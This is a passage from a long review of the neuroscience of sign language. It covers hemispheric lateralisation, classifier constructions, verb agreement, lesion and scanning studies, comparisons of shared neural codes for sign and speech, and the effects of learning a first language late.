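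Hickok and colleagues also doubted that speech was as confined to one hemisphere as the contrast implied. In a study of stroke patients who could hear, those with right-hemisphere damage understood sentences less well than healthy people, and they had more trouble as the grammar got harder. Patients with left-hemisphere damage did even worse.

In a response printed with the article, Corina, Neville and Bavelier said that they had used print to compare two languages that people take in by eye, not as a control for ASL. They had also compared ASL with fluent nonsense signing, which likewise involves a moving person. That answers part of the objection, but nonsense signing is unlikely to carry the emphasis and feeling of real sentences, so subtracting the brain's response to it would not remove the effects of those cues, which print lacks. Hickok and colleagues were right that the study could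 not separate an effect of signing from an effect of watching someone communicate.

### Signing compared with filmed speech

Later studies used the comparison that Hickok and colleagues had asked for, and much of the difference disappeared. In 2002, MacSweeney and colleagues found that BSL and audiovisual English were equally left-lateralised and that both activated the temporal lobes on both sides. Another team found activity on both sides in English speakers who knew no sign language, once they could see the person talking. Corina, Lawyer and Cates accept that this part of the right-hemisphere activity is not specific to signing. The right superior temporal area responds to faces, especially mouths, and signers look at the mouth region when watching someone sign.

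Deaf signers and hearing speakers differ in hearing as well as in language, so comparing them can't fully separate the two effects. Emmorey and three colleagues avoided this problem in *How sensory-motor systems impact the neural organization for language* by testing hearing people who had used both ASL and English from birth. Thirteen of them watched sentences in each language and pressed a button when a sentence made no sense, as in "The wooden fence crosses the late curfew." The baseline was a film of the same signer or speaker doing nothing.

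Signing and speech both activated the inferior frontal gyrus and the superior temporal sulcus in both hemispheres. The shared frontal area measured about 13,000 cubic millimetres on the left and 8,000 on the right. Speech produced more activity than signing only in the superior temporal gyrus on each side, which includes the hearing areas. Signing produced more activity than speech in several areas, with the largest differences in visual areas that respond to movement and smaller ones in the parietal lobes and the cortex that plans movements.

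In a separate experiment, 14 such bilinguals named pictures in either language. Signing produced more activity in the parietal lobes and the cerebellum, which helps control movement, while speaking produced more in the hearing areas, probably because speakers hear themselves. The researchers found no difference in the left inferior frontal gyrus. Unexpectedly, the visual areas were more active during speaking than during signing, and the researchers found the same effect when they reanalysed data from another group. They suspect the brain damps its response to the sight of the signer's own moving hands, much as it damps its response to the sound of a speaker's own voice.

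Most of these differences are to be expected, because signing and speaking use different senses and muscles. The parietal activity during comprehension is harder to explain this way, since a person who is only watching doesn't have to move. The viewers may have been silently imitating the signer to predict what would come next. The sentences may also have contributed, because they described where things were or how they moved, which ASL expresses differently from English.

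### One sentence about a pen and a book

Corina, Lawyer and Cates give the example "The pen rests on a book". After naming the two objects, an ASL signer can use a classifier construction, holding out one flat, open hand for the book and laying the extended finger of the other hand across its back for the pen. The position of the hands shows that the pen is on the book, so the signer doesn't need a separate sign for the English word "on".

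In this construction, handshape seems to be categorical and location graded. Signers choose handshapes from a fixed set, much as they choose words. An extended finger stands for something long and thin, and a signer would not bend it slightly to show a slightly bent pen. The placement of the hands can vary by degrees, so moving the finger towards the edge of the flat hand puts the pen nearer the edge of the book.

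Damage to either hemisphere can disrupt classifier constructions. Emmorey describes a study in which signers with brain damage told a story from pictures. The eight with right-hemisphere damage made significantly more errors on classifier signs than on ordinary signs, while the 13 with left-hemisphere damage made about the same number of errors on both. The left hemisphere therefore seems to matter for both kinds of sign, and the right particularly for classifiers.

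Joanna Atkinson and colleagues found a similar division in the comprehension of British Sign Language. Signers with left-hemisphere damage did worse than healthy signers on every test. Those with right-hemisphere damage understood single signs and ordinary sentences normally, including sentences in which either person could have been the actor. They had trouble with classifier constructions that expressed spatial relations, and with judging how a classifier was placed or turned.

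Emmorey and colleagues then used brain scans to separate the categorical part from the graded part. Deaf signers described pictures that varied in the kind of object, its location or its movement. Choosing a classifier handshape activated the left inferior frontal gyrus and the left inferior temporal cortex, and so did producing an ordinary sign. Expressing location or movement activated the superior parietal lobule in both hemispheres. Emmorey suggests that the left lobule guides the hand to its target, while the right helps convert the pictured scene into positions around the signer's body.

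Thinking about the layout of objects, which people do in any language, partly explains the activity in these parietal areas. Phrases that depend on a point of view, such as "to the left of" and "behind", activated the superior parietal lobule on both sides in deaf people watching ASL and in hearing people following English. But these phrases produced more activity than phrases that don't depend on a point of view, such as "on" and "above", only in ASL. A signer usually shows a scene from their own viewpoint, so the viewer has to rotate it mentally.

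A study of Polish Sign Language controls for meaning more directly. Deaf signers watched sentences that expressed the same locations and movements either with classifier constructions or with ordinary signs. The classifier versions produced more activity in the right superior parietal lobule and in the supramarginal gyrus on both sides. The ordinary signs produced more activity at the front of the superior temporal cortex. People who knew no sign language showed neither difference watching the same films. The differences therefore depended on knowing the language and on which of its constructions the signer used, so neither thinking about space nor seeing hands move can fully explain them.

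The evidence is less consistent than this comparison suggests. When MacSweeney's team compared BSL sentences that use space to show layout with sentences that don't, they found extra parietal activity only on the left. Their spatial sentences included some that hardly require a mental map, such as "The woman shaved her legs", which may have weakened the effect. Newman and colleagues found no extra parietal activity for classifier sentences when their baseline was a complicated film, probably because the film also demanded attention to space. The activity appeared when they used a blank baseline instead.

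### Verbs that move between people

Signers also use space in ordinary grammar. The direction of a signed verb can show who did what to whom, which linguists call verb agreement. According to *ERP correlates of German Sign Language processing in deaf native signers*, the verb moves from the place the signer has assigned to its subject to the place assigned to its object.

Emmorey describes a scanning study in which signers of German Sign Language saw correct sentences, nonsensical sentences, and sentences whose verb moved in the wrong direction. The nonsensical sentences increased activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus. The sentences with misdirected verbs instead increased activity in the right supramarginal gyrus, which the researchers think tracks where the signer has placed each person.

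This is stronger evidence than the classifier results that language itself is handled differently, because marking who did what to whom is a standard example of grammar. But grammar may rely on tracking places without that tracking being part of grammar, just as following a long sentence relies on memory. An agreement error makes the viewer look for a person in the wrong place, and that search could cause the extra activity.

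Electrical recordings from ASL signers also suggest that more than one process is involved. When a verb moved from object to subject instead of from subject to object, reversing the roles, the early brain response was larger over the left side of the head, as it usually is for grammatical errors in speech. When the verb moved towards a location the signer hadn't assigned to anyone, leaving the viewer to work out whom the signer meant, the response was larger over the right.

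Studies of signers with brain damage contain hints of the same thing. Poizner and colleagues tested signers with right-hemisphere damage, and Corina, Lawyer and Cates point out that two of them, S.M. and G.G., did much worse than healthy signers on two tests of spatial grammar, though they did well on the other language tests. So although right-hemisphere damage rarely causes aphasia in signers, it can affect their grammar.

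### The parietal lobes and the planning of signs

The superior parietal lobule is also active when the message is not about space. Emmorey describes recordings from the surface of the brain in hearing patients who used both ASL and English. Activity in the left superior parietal lobule rose about 120 milliseconds before the hand began to make a sign, but not before speech or an ordinary reaching movement. In a related study, electrical stimulation of this area interfered with signing but not with speaking.

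The left superior parietal lobule's role in planning where the hand goes would explain much of this. In scans, signs that touch the body activate the area more than signs made in the space in front of the body, which fits this explanation. But the planning role does not explain why ordinary reaching did not produce the same early activity. The area may plan signs in particular, or learned and precisely aimed movements in general, including signs. Reaching towards a target is probably too simple a comparison to show which.

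The right side may matter more for understanding signs. Banaszkiewicz (2020) used magnetic pulses from outside the skull to briefly disrupt the superior parietal lobule during a task with single signs. Disrupting the right side made both deaf signers and hearing learners less accurate, while disrupting the left affected only the learners. This is causal evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with Atkinson's finding that people with right-hemisphere damage understood single signs normally. One possible reason is that stroke patients, unlike volunteers in an experiment, have had months to adapt. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty.

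The parietal lobes may have a further role in following a long story. Zimmermann, Tomaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalistic sign language differently synchronizes frontotemporal language network and parietal areas*, showed 20 deaf native signers a Polish Sign Language version of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Fall of the House of Usher". The signers also watched the story with its sentences or its words scrambled, and a nonsense story made of invented signs. The researchers looked for areas whose activity rose and fell together across viewers. In the frontal and temporal language areas, this synchrony was greater for sentences than for scrambled words, and greater for words than for nonsense. In the parietal areas, it was greatest for the intact story.

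A signer telling a story assigns locations in space to the characters and refers back to them, so following the story might well require parietal areas. But the study included no speakers, so it can't show whether a spoken story would have had the same effect.

### Deaf signers who lean to the right

Nearly all of this research compares group averages. *Individual Differences in Language Lateralization among Deaf Signers* (Zimmermann, Tomaszewski and Bedny, 2025) measured lateralisation in each person, and its results challenge both sides of the 1998 dispute. The study was presented as a conference poster, and no full paper seems to have appeared.

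Researchers scanned 20 deaf native signers of Polish Sign Language, 15 deaf people who had learned it later, and 18 hearing people who had signed from birth. Everyone watched signed sentences and scrambled films with the same amount of movement, as well as a 20-minute signed story. All three groups used the frontal and temporal language areas in both hemispheres.

For each person, the researchers compared the number of active voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, in the two hemispheres. The usual formula for such an index is

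LI = (L − R) / (L + R),

where L and R are the numbers of active voxels on the left and right. As in the pooled scans, positive scores mean a lean to the left. The hearing signers averaged 0.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.24, so they leaned modestly but reliably to the left. The deaf signers averaged −0.17, with an interval from −0.34 to just below zero. On that formula, about 57 per cent of the active voxels were on the left in the hearing signers, and about 58 per cent were on the right in the deaf signers.

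Zimmermann and colleagues describe deaf signers as bilateral on average, but individuals varied widely. Their scores ranged from −1 to 1, and half leaned to the right, among both native and later signers. Hearing signers varied much less. Noise in the scans probably doesn't explain the variation, because deaf signers who leaned to one side for the sentences tended to lean to the same side for the story.

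The first premise of step one is that signers and speakers share left-hemisphere areas. If these results hold up, that premise is true of the average signer in many studies but may be false of a large minority of deaf people, or even half of them, who may use the matching areas in the right hemisphere instead.

The spatial nature of signing also fails to explain why it draws in the right hemisphere. Hearing native signers watched the same films, with the same use of space, but their brain activity was stronger on the left. Late learning doesn't explain the difference either, since the deaf native signers resembled the deaf people who had learned later. The remaining explanation, which Zimmermann and colleagues favour, is hearing itself or early experience of speech.

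Neville and colleagues found a hint of this in 1998. In the frontal areas, activity for ASL tended to be stronger on the left in their hearing signers, while in deaf signers it was equal on the two sides or stronger on the right. The researchers suggested that learning a spoken language early affects how these areas handle ASL. The match with the Polish study is imperfect, though, because Neville's hearing signers also varied a lot from person to person.

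The lesion evidence is harder to reconcile with the poster. All ten signers with right-hemisphere damage in Hickok's group study could still name things almost perfectly. If half of deaf signers depended on the right hemisphere for language, and a stroke there made them aphasic, the chance that all ten would escape aphasia would be about one in a thousand. The odds are less extreme in practice because some strokes miss the areas needed for language. Hickok and colleagues also cite a deaf signer whose hemispheres doctors tested one at a time with a barbiturate. The patient could sign with only the left hemisphere working, but not with only the right.

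The most likely explanation for these findings is that the right hemisphere takes part in understanding signs but isn't essential. Counting active voxels measures only how widely activity spreads. The task probably matters too, since people in the Polish study watched signing, while many of the aphasia tests required them to sign, and producing signs is more strongly left-lateralised than watching them. *Cerebral lateralisation during signed and spoken language production in children born deaf* reports that production was no less left-lateralised in deaf children than in hearing children at the same language level.

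Some of the conflict remains. Signers with right-hemisphere damage were also good at understanding simple commands. And in the experiments that Trettenbrein and colleagues pooled, activity in Broca's area was strongly left-lateralised. If half of the people in those experiments had leaned to the right there, the pooled result should have been close to even. The rightward lean in the Polish study may lie mostly outside Broca's area, or that sample may have been unusual. Researchers could learn more by using magnetic pulses to disrupt each hemisphere in deaf people who lean strongly to one side, and comparing how much each disruption impairs their language.

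Even if the result stands, it weakens the first premise of step one more than its conclusion. The native signers whose brain activity leaned to the right had known Polish Sign Language all their lives. If people can have the same competence with either hemisphere dominant, then competence doesn't depend on one fixed set of left-hemisphere areas, and it needn't depend on hearing. Early hearing may influence which hemisphere is dominant. The argument would then have to rely more on what deaf signers can do with language and less on where their brain activity appears.

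### Faces as part of language

Signers use their faces for grammar as well as to express emotion. The ASL signs NOT-YET and LATE differ only in that the tongue sticks out for NOT-YET. Pressed lips can add the meaning "effortlessly" to a verb. Emmorey describes a study in which facial expressions that modify verbs in this way activated face-sensitive areas more strongly in the left hemisphere than in the right, but only in deaf signers.

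Akshi, Saccone and colleagues (2026), in *Face Network is Engaged in Sign Language Processing*, studied the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Eight deaf adults watched ASL sentences, films of actions with matching meanings, and blurred films. They also saw faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The parts of the area that responded most to faces responded about equally to ASL and to the action films, so they were apparently responding to the sight of a person moving, not to language specifically.

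Other points in the same area responded more to ASL than to actions, and also responded more to faces and bodies than to objects or scenes. When the team looked for points with a preference for written English in deaf people, or for spoken English in 14 hearing people who didn't sign, they found no such link with faces and bodies. They conclude that experience of ASL specialises part of the face area for the parts of the body that signers use. The result is preliminary because the study had only eight signers, but the comparison with English makes it more than a finding that signers look at faces.

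Work on British Sign Language (BSL) shows that mouth movements have their own effect on brain activity. The BSL signs for "Asian" and "blue" use the same hand movement, and only the mouth distinguishes them. *Moving from hand to mouth* reports that signs with mouth movements of this kind produce different patterns of activity in the temporal lobe from signs without them, even though the viewer has to recognise a sign in both cases. The patterns should not differ if the system for understanding signs is what the article calls "articulation-blind".

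### Do the differences belong to language or to its input and output?

Nearly all the differences between signing and speaking in the brain may lie in how people perceive and produce language. Hickok and colleagues proposed in 1998 that signing and speech each have their own system for extracting language from what a person sees or hears, and that a common system then processes the words and grammar. This would explain why signers use visual areas, face areas and areas that plan reaching, while speakers use hearing areas and the cortex that moves the mouth.

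The timing of brain activity fits this view well. Emmorey describes a study in which deaf signers matched signs to pictures while hearing people matched spoken words to the same pictures. The first response came after about 100 milliseconds, in visual cortex for signs and in auditory cortex for words, and it was the same whether or not the sign or word matched the picture. By 300 to 350 milliseconds the brain was responding to meaning, and both groups used largely the same temporal areas, more on the left than the right. Inubushi and Sakai's finding that frontal activity specific to grammar in Japanese Sign Language was clearly on the left also supports this view.

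Corina, Lawyer and Cates think that people who call the right hemisphere's contribution "extra-linguistic" have taken speech as the standard and defined language as whatever speakers do with the left hemisphere. In the sentence about the pen and the book, the place where the finger lands expresses "on", so removing it as mere input would remove part of the sentence. Signers can also use space for abstract ideas, such as by setting up two theories on either side of the body and then referring to each by its place. In the timing study, too, one left parietal area responded to meaning in signs but not in spoken words.

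The right-hemisphere activity has other possible explanations. It might reflect general spatial processing, or a spoken language that nobody has yet scanned might need the same areas for its grammar. But researchers who attribute signers' difficulties after right-hemisphere damage to a general spatial problem have rarely specified the problem.

The first answer explains more of the evidence, including most of the differences in the visual, hearing and motor areas. It is weakest for classifier constructions and verb agreement, where the channel affects how the grammar works. If location is part of the grammar in these cases, the brain areas shared with speech do not fully account for competence in ASL, and only words and much of grammar are independent of the channel.

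Linguists disagree about whether the graded part of a classifier construction counts as language, and some regard it as closer to gesture. Speakers also use their hands to show where things are, but the woman speaking English in the direct comparison by Emmorey's team kept her hands still. The study therefore compared signing that showed a layout with speech that only described one. A closer match would be a speaker who says that the pen is on the book while showing the pen's position with her hands.

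## Whether shared brain areas mean shared processing

The idea that speech and signing express a single language capacity relies heavily on brain scans in which both activate some of the same areas. But a shared area may do a different job for each, or it may contain separate groups of cells for speech and for signing, mixed too closely for a scanner to tell apart. Emmorey raises this possibility for the supramarginal gyrus, whose upper part may deal only with the form of signs, while a part further forward may do work that speech also needs.

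Signers would be just as fluent if signing and speech used separate cells. But signing and speech might then be two abilities located close together in the brain, rather than one ability with two channels.

Overlap between groups is especially weak evidence, because language areas sit in slightly different places in different people. Terhune-Cotter, McCullough and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Modality and Early Language Experience on the Neural Network*, avoided this problem by mapping the areas that responded to ASL in each of 19 deaf signers, then measuring how the same areas responded to written English. In both languages, the frontal and temporal areas responded more to real sentences than to sentences of made-up words. The two languages therefore overlap within individual brains, though not necessarily in the same cells.

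Recordings from single neurons can show whether the same cells respond to language in two sensory channels. In *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, 21 people with electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment read and heard the same sentences. Some cells responded only to print, including one that fired for words containing the letter "w" unless it came first. Other cells, mainly in the middle temporal and inferior frontal areas, responded to both print and speech. One of these fired slightly more for questions than for statements, whether written or spoken.

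So the brain can use the same cells for language that arrives by eye and by ear. But print and speech here were two forms of one language, and hearing people learn to read by linking letters to sounds. No comparable recordings seem to exist for signing and speech, so researchers must rely on less direct methods.

### Damage to one language or both

If one mechanism serves both signing and speech, damage to it should disrupt both in the same way. Haluts, Levy and Friedmann (2025), in *Bimodal aphasia and dysgraphia*, describe a patient they call Sunny, a 42-year-old hearing woman who had a stroke in the left temporal and parietal lobes. She spoke Hebrew, Romanian and English. She had learned Israeli Sign Language as an adult and used it every day.

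When Sunny spoke, she swapped, replaced, added or left out sounds. When she signed, she made similar errors with handshape, location, movement and the direction her hand faced. In both, she also replaced whole units, such as one number with another. She had no trouble with meaning or grammar. Haluts and colleagues traced the errors to a short-term store that holds the parts of a word while a person assembles it.

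The match between Sunny's errors in the two languages is more informative than her having trouble in both, since strokes often damage neighbouring areas together. But her errors would also match if the stroke had damaged two separate stores that work in the same way. Haluts and colleagues are therefore more confident that the two languages have the same design than that they use the same brain tissue. Sunny also learned to sign late, and may have built on her spoken languages to do so.

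Other patients show that brain damage can severely impair spoken language but spare the ability to learn signs. *Acquisition of Signs from American Sign Language in Hearing Individuals* (Anderson, Damasio and colleagues, 1992) describes three hearing people with severe aphasia who had known no signs before their illness. One was a graduate student who, after a stroke, could produce almost no English nouns or verbs. After ten lessons over about two weeks, he correctly produced 98 of 100 signs on a test. A second man, who had been taking lessons for a year, correctly produced 127 of 135.

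These men still knew what they wanted to say, and signs gave them another way to express it. The brain must therefore store the forms of spoken words at least partly apart from whatever the men learned. That may not have been language, because a hundred signs are far fewer than a language has, and the men may have learned them as useful gestures.

A brain infection had destroyed most of the left temporal lobe of the third patient, a 28-year-old woman, but spared the back of its upper part, where the two men had damage. She learned 81 of 100 signs but could hardly combine them. She correctly described only two of ten simple events shown with toy figures, such as a man kicking a horse, while each of the men described at least 70 per cent correctly. Her memory for other kinds of sequence was normal. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the front of the left temporal lobe helps link concepts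 to words and signs, especially when people combine them. This fits the later finding that the region is active when signers and speakers plan two-word phrases.

### Comparing patterns of activity

Scans can also provide better evidence than overlap if researchers look at the pattern of activity inside an area. Suppose the spoken word "cat" activates the first and third voxels of a small area, while the sign CAT activates the second and fourth. An ordinary analysis would find that the area responds equally to both because the average activity is the same, even though the two patterns share no active voxels.

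Representational similarity analysis measures how alike such patterns are. Imagine that people hear the words "cat", "dog" and "apple" and also see the three signs. Researchers record a pattern for each of the six and calculate the distance between every pair. One simple measure is

d = 1 − r,

where r is the correlation between two patterns across voxels. Identical patterns have a distance of 0, and unrelated patterns have a distance of 1. The invented numbers below show three possible results for the spoken word "cat".

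| Distance from spoken "cat" to | Individual concepts shared | Only categories shared | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sign CAT | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| the sign DOG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| the sign APPLE | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If speech and sign share individual concepts, a spoken word should be closest to its own sign. If they share only categories, "cat" should be equally close to CAT and DOG, and closer to both than to APPLE.

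A weaker version of the method makes comparisons only within each language. It tests whether "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "apple" in speech, and whether the same is true in sign. Both could be true even if the two languages used entirely different voxels, so a match would show that they organise meanings similarly, but not that they share a neural code.

### Shared categories but not shared words

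In *Sign and Speech Share Partially Overlapping Conceptual Representations*, Evans, Price and colleagues (2019) used the stronger version. They scanned 17 hearing people who were bilingual in BSL and English, most of whom had learned to sign from deaf parents. The participants heard or saw nine items: three fruits, three animals and three kinds of transport. They had to press a button whenever something else appeared, such as a house.

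Two speakers and two signers produced the items. Within each language, the researchers compared only items from different people, so that a match could not come from a familiar voice or from seeing the same film twice. Their measure of distance was also more careful than a simple correlation. In outline, it was

d = (a₁ − b₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a₂ − b₂),

where a and b are the patterns for two items, the numbers 1 and 2 mark separate scanning runs, and Σ describes the noise that voxels have in common. Noise in one run is unrelated to noise in another, so the distance averages zero when two patterns don't really differ.

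Only one area, in the middle and lower parts of the left temporal lobe towards the back, passed all the tests for shared meaning. In this area, the activity patterns for spoken words and signs for animals resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns for fruit or transport. The grouping by category was about as clear between the two languages as within each one.

The result was different for individual items. The area had a distinct pattern for the spoken word "lion", whoever said it, and a distinct pattern for the sign LION, whoever signed it, but the researchers found no evidence that the two patterns matched. Other areas also distinguished individual spoken words or individual signs, but these were hearing areas for speech and visual areas for sign. Their patterns varied with the speaker or signer and showed no grouping by category, so they probably reflected the form of the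 words and signs.

Evans and colleagues concluded that language acts as a "subtle filter" on how people understand the world. They suggest that both languages draw on the same store of meanings but weight its parts differently. For instance, a sign may emphasise how people hold an object, or cover a different range of meanings from the English word. The result surprised them because they had previously taken the overlap in scans as a sign of extensive similarity.

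The filter is one possible explanation, but with 17 people and nine items, the study could also have missed a weak match between individual words and signs. Low sensitivity can't fully explain the result, though, because the patterns for individual items matched significantly better within a language than between languages.

A more serious possibility is that word forms caused that difference. Two people who say "lion" make similar sounds, and two people who sign LION make similar movements. If the area stores some information about form as well as meaning, its patterns will match better within a language than between languages, even when the meanings are fully shared. The researchers checked that the patterns did not depend on who was speaking or signing, but the area could still store a more abstract record of the word's form. On current evidence, this explanation seems at least as likely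 as the filter.

The difference may also have little to do with signing. Evans and colleagues cite a study of French-English bilinguals that likewise failed to match individual words across the two languages. The task may have made the categories stand out, since participants had to check every item against the same three categories.

Bilinguals in any study may be translating in their heads. *ERP Evidence for Co-Activation of English Words* reports electrical recordings suggesting that English words become active when people recognise ASL signs. But translation would probably have made individual signs match their English words, and Evans and colleagues found no such match, even though participants had translated every sign aloud before the scan and the signers on film mouthed the words. Silent translation is therefore unlikely to explain the shared categories.

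The same group has planned a follow-up with deaf people who have signed BSL from early in life. Evans, Terhune-Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representations of semantic and phonological structure of British Sign Language*, will compare signs with printed English words for animals and household objects. Participants will see both, so the study should help show whether the earlier mismatch came from comparing sound with sight or from testing hearing people. The researchers predict that signs and words will match for both categories and individual concepts, and that the match for individual concepts will be closer in better readers. They had not recruited participants when they published the plan, so there are no results.

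The team's other main prediction is that deaf signers simulate the form of signs while reading English. If they do, a positive result would be hard to interpret. When someone reading "cat" mentally produces the sign CAT, the patterns could match because both contain the sign, rather than because print and signing lead to the same concept.

### Training on English and testing on ASL

An encoding model makes it possible to test whole sentences. Researchers first use a language model to turn each sentence into a vector. They then find, for each voxel, the set of weights that best predicts its activity from the numbers in the vector:

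predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Here the x values describe the sentence and the weights w describe the voxel. If weights learned from one language also predict the voxel's activity in another, the voxel probably responds to something the two languages share.

Hillis and Kraemer (2026), in *Reading the signs*, tried this with 32 hearing English speakers who were learning ASL. In the scanner, before their first lesson, they listened to about an hour of English stories and watched film of ASL sentences. They then studied for three weeks, with about five hours a week on an app and half an hour in conversation with an expert, and were scanned again. The vectors came from a network that processes only text, so each ASL sentence needed an English translation.

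After the course, the model trained on spoken English predicted responses to ASL better than chance in seven areas, including the posterior superior temporal sulcus on both sides and the left superior temporal gyrus. Before the course, it did so in none. Its predictions were best for the sentences that participants translated most accurately. Participants saw ASL sentences at both scans, so a simple response to moving hands is unlikely to explain the result, and understanding the signs seems to have mattered.

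But the participants could have understood the signs by translating them into English. Beginners often do this, and the study encouraged it. Hillis and Kraemer had them translate the film clips just before the second scan and then answer written English questions about the clips in the scanner. The first scan had no such questions, so the task had changed as well as the participants' knowledge. If they were silently saying "My grandma has a green jacket" to themselves, a model trained on English should predict their brain activity, whether or not ASL and English share a code in fluent signers.

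An earlier study by Hillis, *Neural patterns reflect semantic representation in novice sign language learners* (2025), leaves the same doubt. After only a few hours of study, learners' neural patterns for new ASL nouns overlapped with those for English. The overlap was related to how well learners understood the signs, but learners who were good at translating the signs into English would also understand them well. These studies show how quickly English speakers can connect signs to what they already know, but they can't show how a deaf native signer's brain processes ASL or whether it would use the same code as a speaker's brain.

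*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) avoids the translation problem by using different people for each spoken language. The study used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. The researchers trained encoding models on eight of the story's nine parts, using vectors from language models that had each learned from text in only one language. They then predicted, for example, English listeners' brain activity during the ninth part and compared the prediction with the activity of French and Chinese listeners.

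The predictions worked across languages in nearly all the areas where they worked within a language, though they were slightly weaker. The difference was significant in the early hearing areas and the superior temporal gyrus, where the brain probably processes the sounds of a particular language. Each group was listening to its own language, so silent translation is a poor explanation for the match.

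This is the strongest evidence here that different languages can lead to similar patterns of meaning in different people's brains, but everyone in the study listened to speech. The match also extended beyond the language network to areas involved in following a story's events, some of which might respond similarly to a silent film. The study also used professional translations of a single children's book, which would tend to make the languages look alike.

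Researchers could use the same design with signing. They could train a model on hearing people listening to a story and test it on deaf native signers watching the story in ASL, then do the reverse. Successful prediction in both directions would be much better evidence of shared processing than overlap or the results from beginners.

### How much is shared at each level

The brain seems to process the sounds of speech and the visible form of signs mostly separately, though it organises them in similar ways. The difference appears early. In *Language Experience Impacts Brain Activation for Spoken and Signed Language in Infancy*, a computer used activity in infants' left hemispheres to identify whether they were receiving spoken or signed language, and was right 65 per cent of the time. That may only reflect the difference between hearing and seeing. If any processing of form is shared, it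 is most likely the assembly of words and signs, because Sunny made such similar errors in both, but evidence from one late learner is not conclusive.

Researchers don't yet know whether individual words and signs share a neural code. The best test in fluent bilinguals found no match, but that could be because the neural patterns reflected form as well as meaning. The evidence for shared categories is stronger because it comes from directly comparing speech and sign in people who knew both well. However, that evidence is limited to one brain area and nine items, and all the participants could hear.

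The evidence on phrases is stronger for similar processing than for shared processing. Emmorey reports that a representational similarity analysis confirmed the close match between signers and speakers planning two-word phrases. Terhune-Cotter and Emmorey (2024), in *Decoding Lexical and Supralexical Processes in American Sign Language Comprehension*, found another parallel in 15 deaf signers who had learned ASL before the age of five. They trained a computer to use patterns of brain activity to distinguish sentences from lists of unconnected signs, and lists of nouns from lists of verbs. It could distinguish nouns from verbs using activity across much of the temporal and visual cortex, but could distinguish sentences from lists only in small parts of the inferior frontal gyrus.

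An earlier study of spoken English also found that information about words was much easier to detect than information about sentences. But ASL nouns and verbs tend to be signed with different movements, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The researchers also trained and tested the computer only on ASL, so the similar result in English does not show that the two languages use the same patterns to build sentences.

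## Language learned late, by touch, or from print alone

Studies of fluent signers show how the brain handles a language someone already knows, but not what that person needed to learn it. Learning may require a usable channel early in life and other people to communicate with. The evidence comes from people who lacked part of this. Some deaf people learned their first language late, and some deaf children had no language around them to learn. Some DeafBlind people communicate by touch. Some deaf people learn English mainly by reading, which makes them the closest human parallel to a model that learns from text.

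### Deaf people who learn a first language late

Only about 5 per cent of deaf people have deaf parents who sign (MacSweeney, Waters and colleagues, 2008, *Phonological processing in deaf signers*). Nearly all the others encounter a sign language later, if at all. Lip-reading is a poor substitute for hearing, because many of the movements that produce speech are invisible. Hearing aids and cochlear implants give some deaf children good access to speech, but nobody can reliably predict which ones.

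Parents often hear that they should try speech first. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes professionals who recommend signing only as a back-up if speech therapy fails, and Kuntze and Golos note that many deaf children spend much of their childhood in intensive speech and listening training. If the training doesn't work, a child can reach school age without any full language. This is called language deprivation, and it can happen in an affectionate, comfortable home.

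In a 2002 paper, the linguist Rachel Mayberry and two colleagues compared two groups of deaf adults who had started learning ASL at similar ages, well after early childhood. One group had been deaf from birth and had learned little language before ASL. The other had grown up hearing and speaking English and had become deaf later. The second group did much better on ASL sentences, so the late start on ASL alone can't explain the first group's difficulties.

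The researchers found a similar effect for English. Deaf adults who had signed from early childhood did about as well on English sentences as hearing adults who had learned English after another spoken language. Deaf adults with no early language did much worse. MacSweeney and colleagues cite a related finding by Mayberry that native signers judge the grammar of written English better than late signers do, although both groups first encounter written English at the same age.

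These results are better evidence than most brain scans that language does not depend on any one channel. An early spoken language helps people learn a signed one, and an early signed language helps them learn a written one, so something must carry over between channels. It may be knowledge of how languages work, or something less specific, such as the benefit of years of conversation with one's parents.

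In *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, people who had learned British Sign Language (BSL) before about the age of eight judged its grammar better the earlier they had started, even after the researchers controlled for reading age and non-verbal intelligence. Among people who had learned BSL after eight, the starting age made no difference, probably because English was already serving as their first language.

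Late learning also affects brain activity. In *Age of learning affects the neural correlates of sentence structure processing*, Mayberry, Ilkbasaran and colleagues (2026) tested 33 adults who were born deaf and were first exposed to ASL at ages from birth to 21. Those who learned ASL by age five understood its sentences well, and their left inferior frontal gyrus responded more to sentences than to lists of signs, as it does in hearing speakers. Those who learned it in late childhood or adolescence understood simple sentences but not sentences with two clauses, and their left inferior frontal gyrus responded more to lists than to sentences.

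This was a conference poster, and it leaves open which difference came first. An unusual frontal response could make complex sentences hard to understand. Or the response could be unusual because people who can't work out how a sentence fits together have little structure for that area to process.

Late learners do not always show a weaker frontal response to language. MacSweeney and colleagues showed 20 deaf adults pairs of pictures and asked them to decide whether the English names rhymed or, in a separate task, whether the BSL signs were made at the same place on the body. The eight late signers were as accurate as the 12 native signers, but their left inferior frontal gyrus was more active in both tasks. Perhaps the area is more active when late learners can do a task, and less active when they process grammar they never fully learned. These late signers were also unusual because they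 read well and five of them had learned BSL between the ages of 17 and 21, after attending schools that taught in spoken English. Some may therefore have had a good deal of English first.

### Why the same sensory history matters

A difference between deaf and hearing people could come from missing sound or from missing language. Wang, Wang and Bi avoided this problem in *Early language exposure affects neural mechanisms of semantic representations* by comparing deaf people with each other. Sixteen had used Chinese Sign Language from birth. The other 23 had hearing parents and had started signing between ages 4 and 10, at about 7 on average. All of them had been deaf from birth or early childhood, so a lack of sound could not explain a difference between the groups.

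In the scanner, participants read 90 familiar words and thought about what they meant. Forty named animals, body parts or artefacts, and 50 were abstract words such as "reason". The researchers used representational similarity analysis to test whether words with related meanings produced similar patterns of brain activity.

In the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, this match between meaning and brain activity was weaker in the late signers. For abstract words alone, the researchers detected it only in native signers. The area also responded more to abstract words than to concrete ones in both groups, but the difference was smaller in late signers. Wang and colleagues think this area holds knowledge gained from language rather than from the senses, partly because it also seems to hold knowledge of colour in people born blind.

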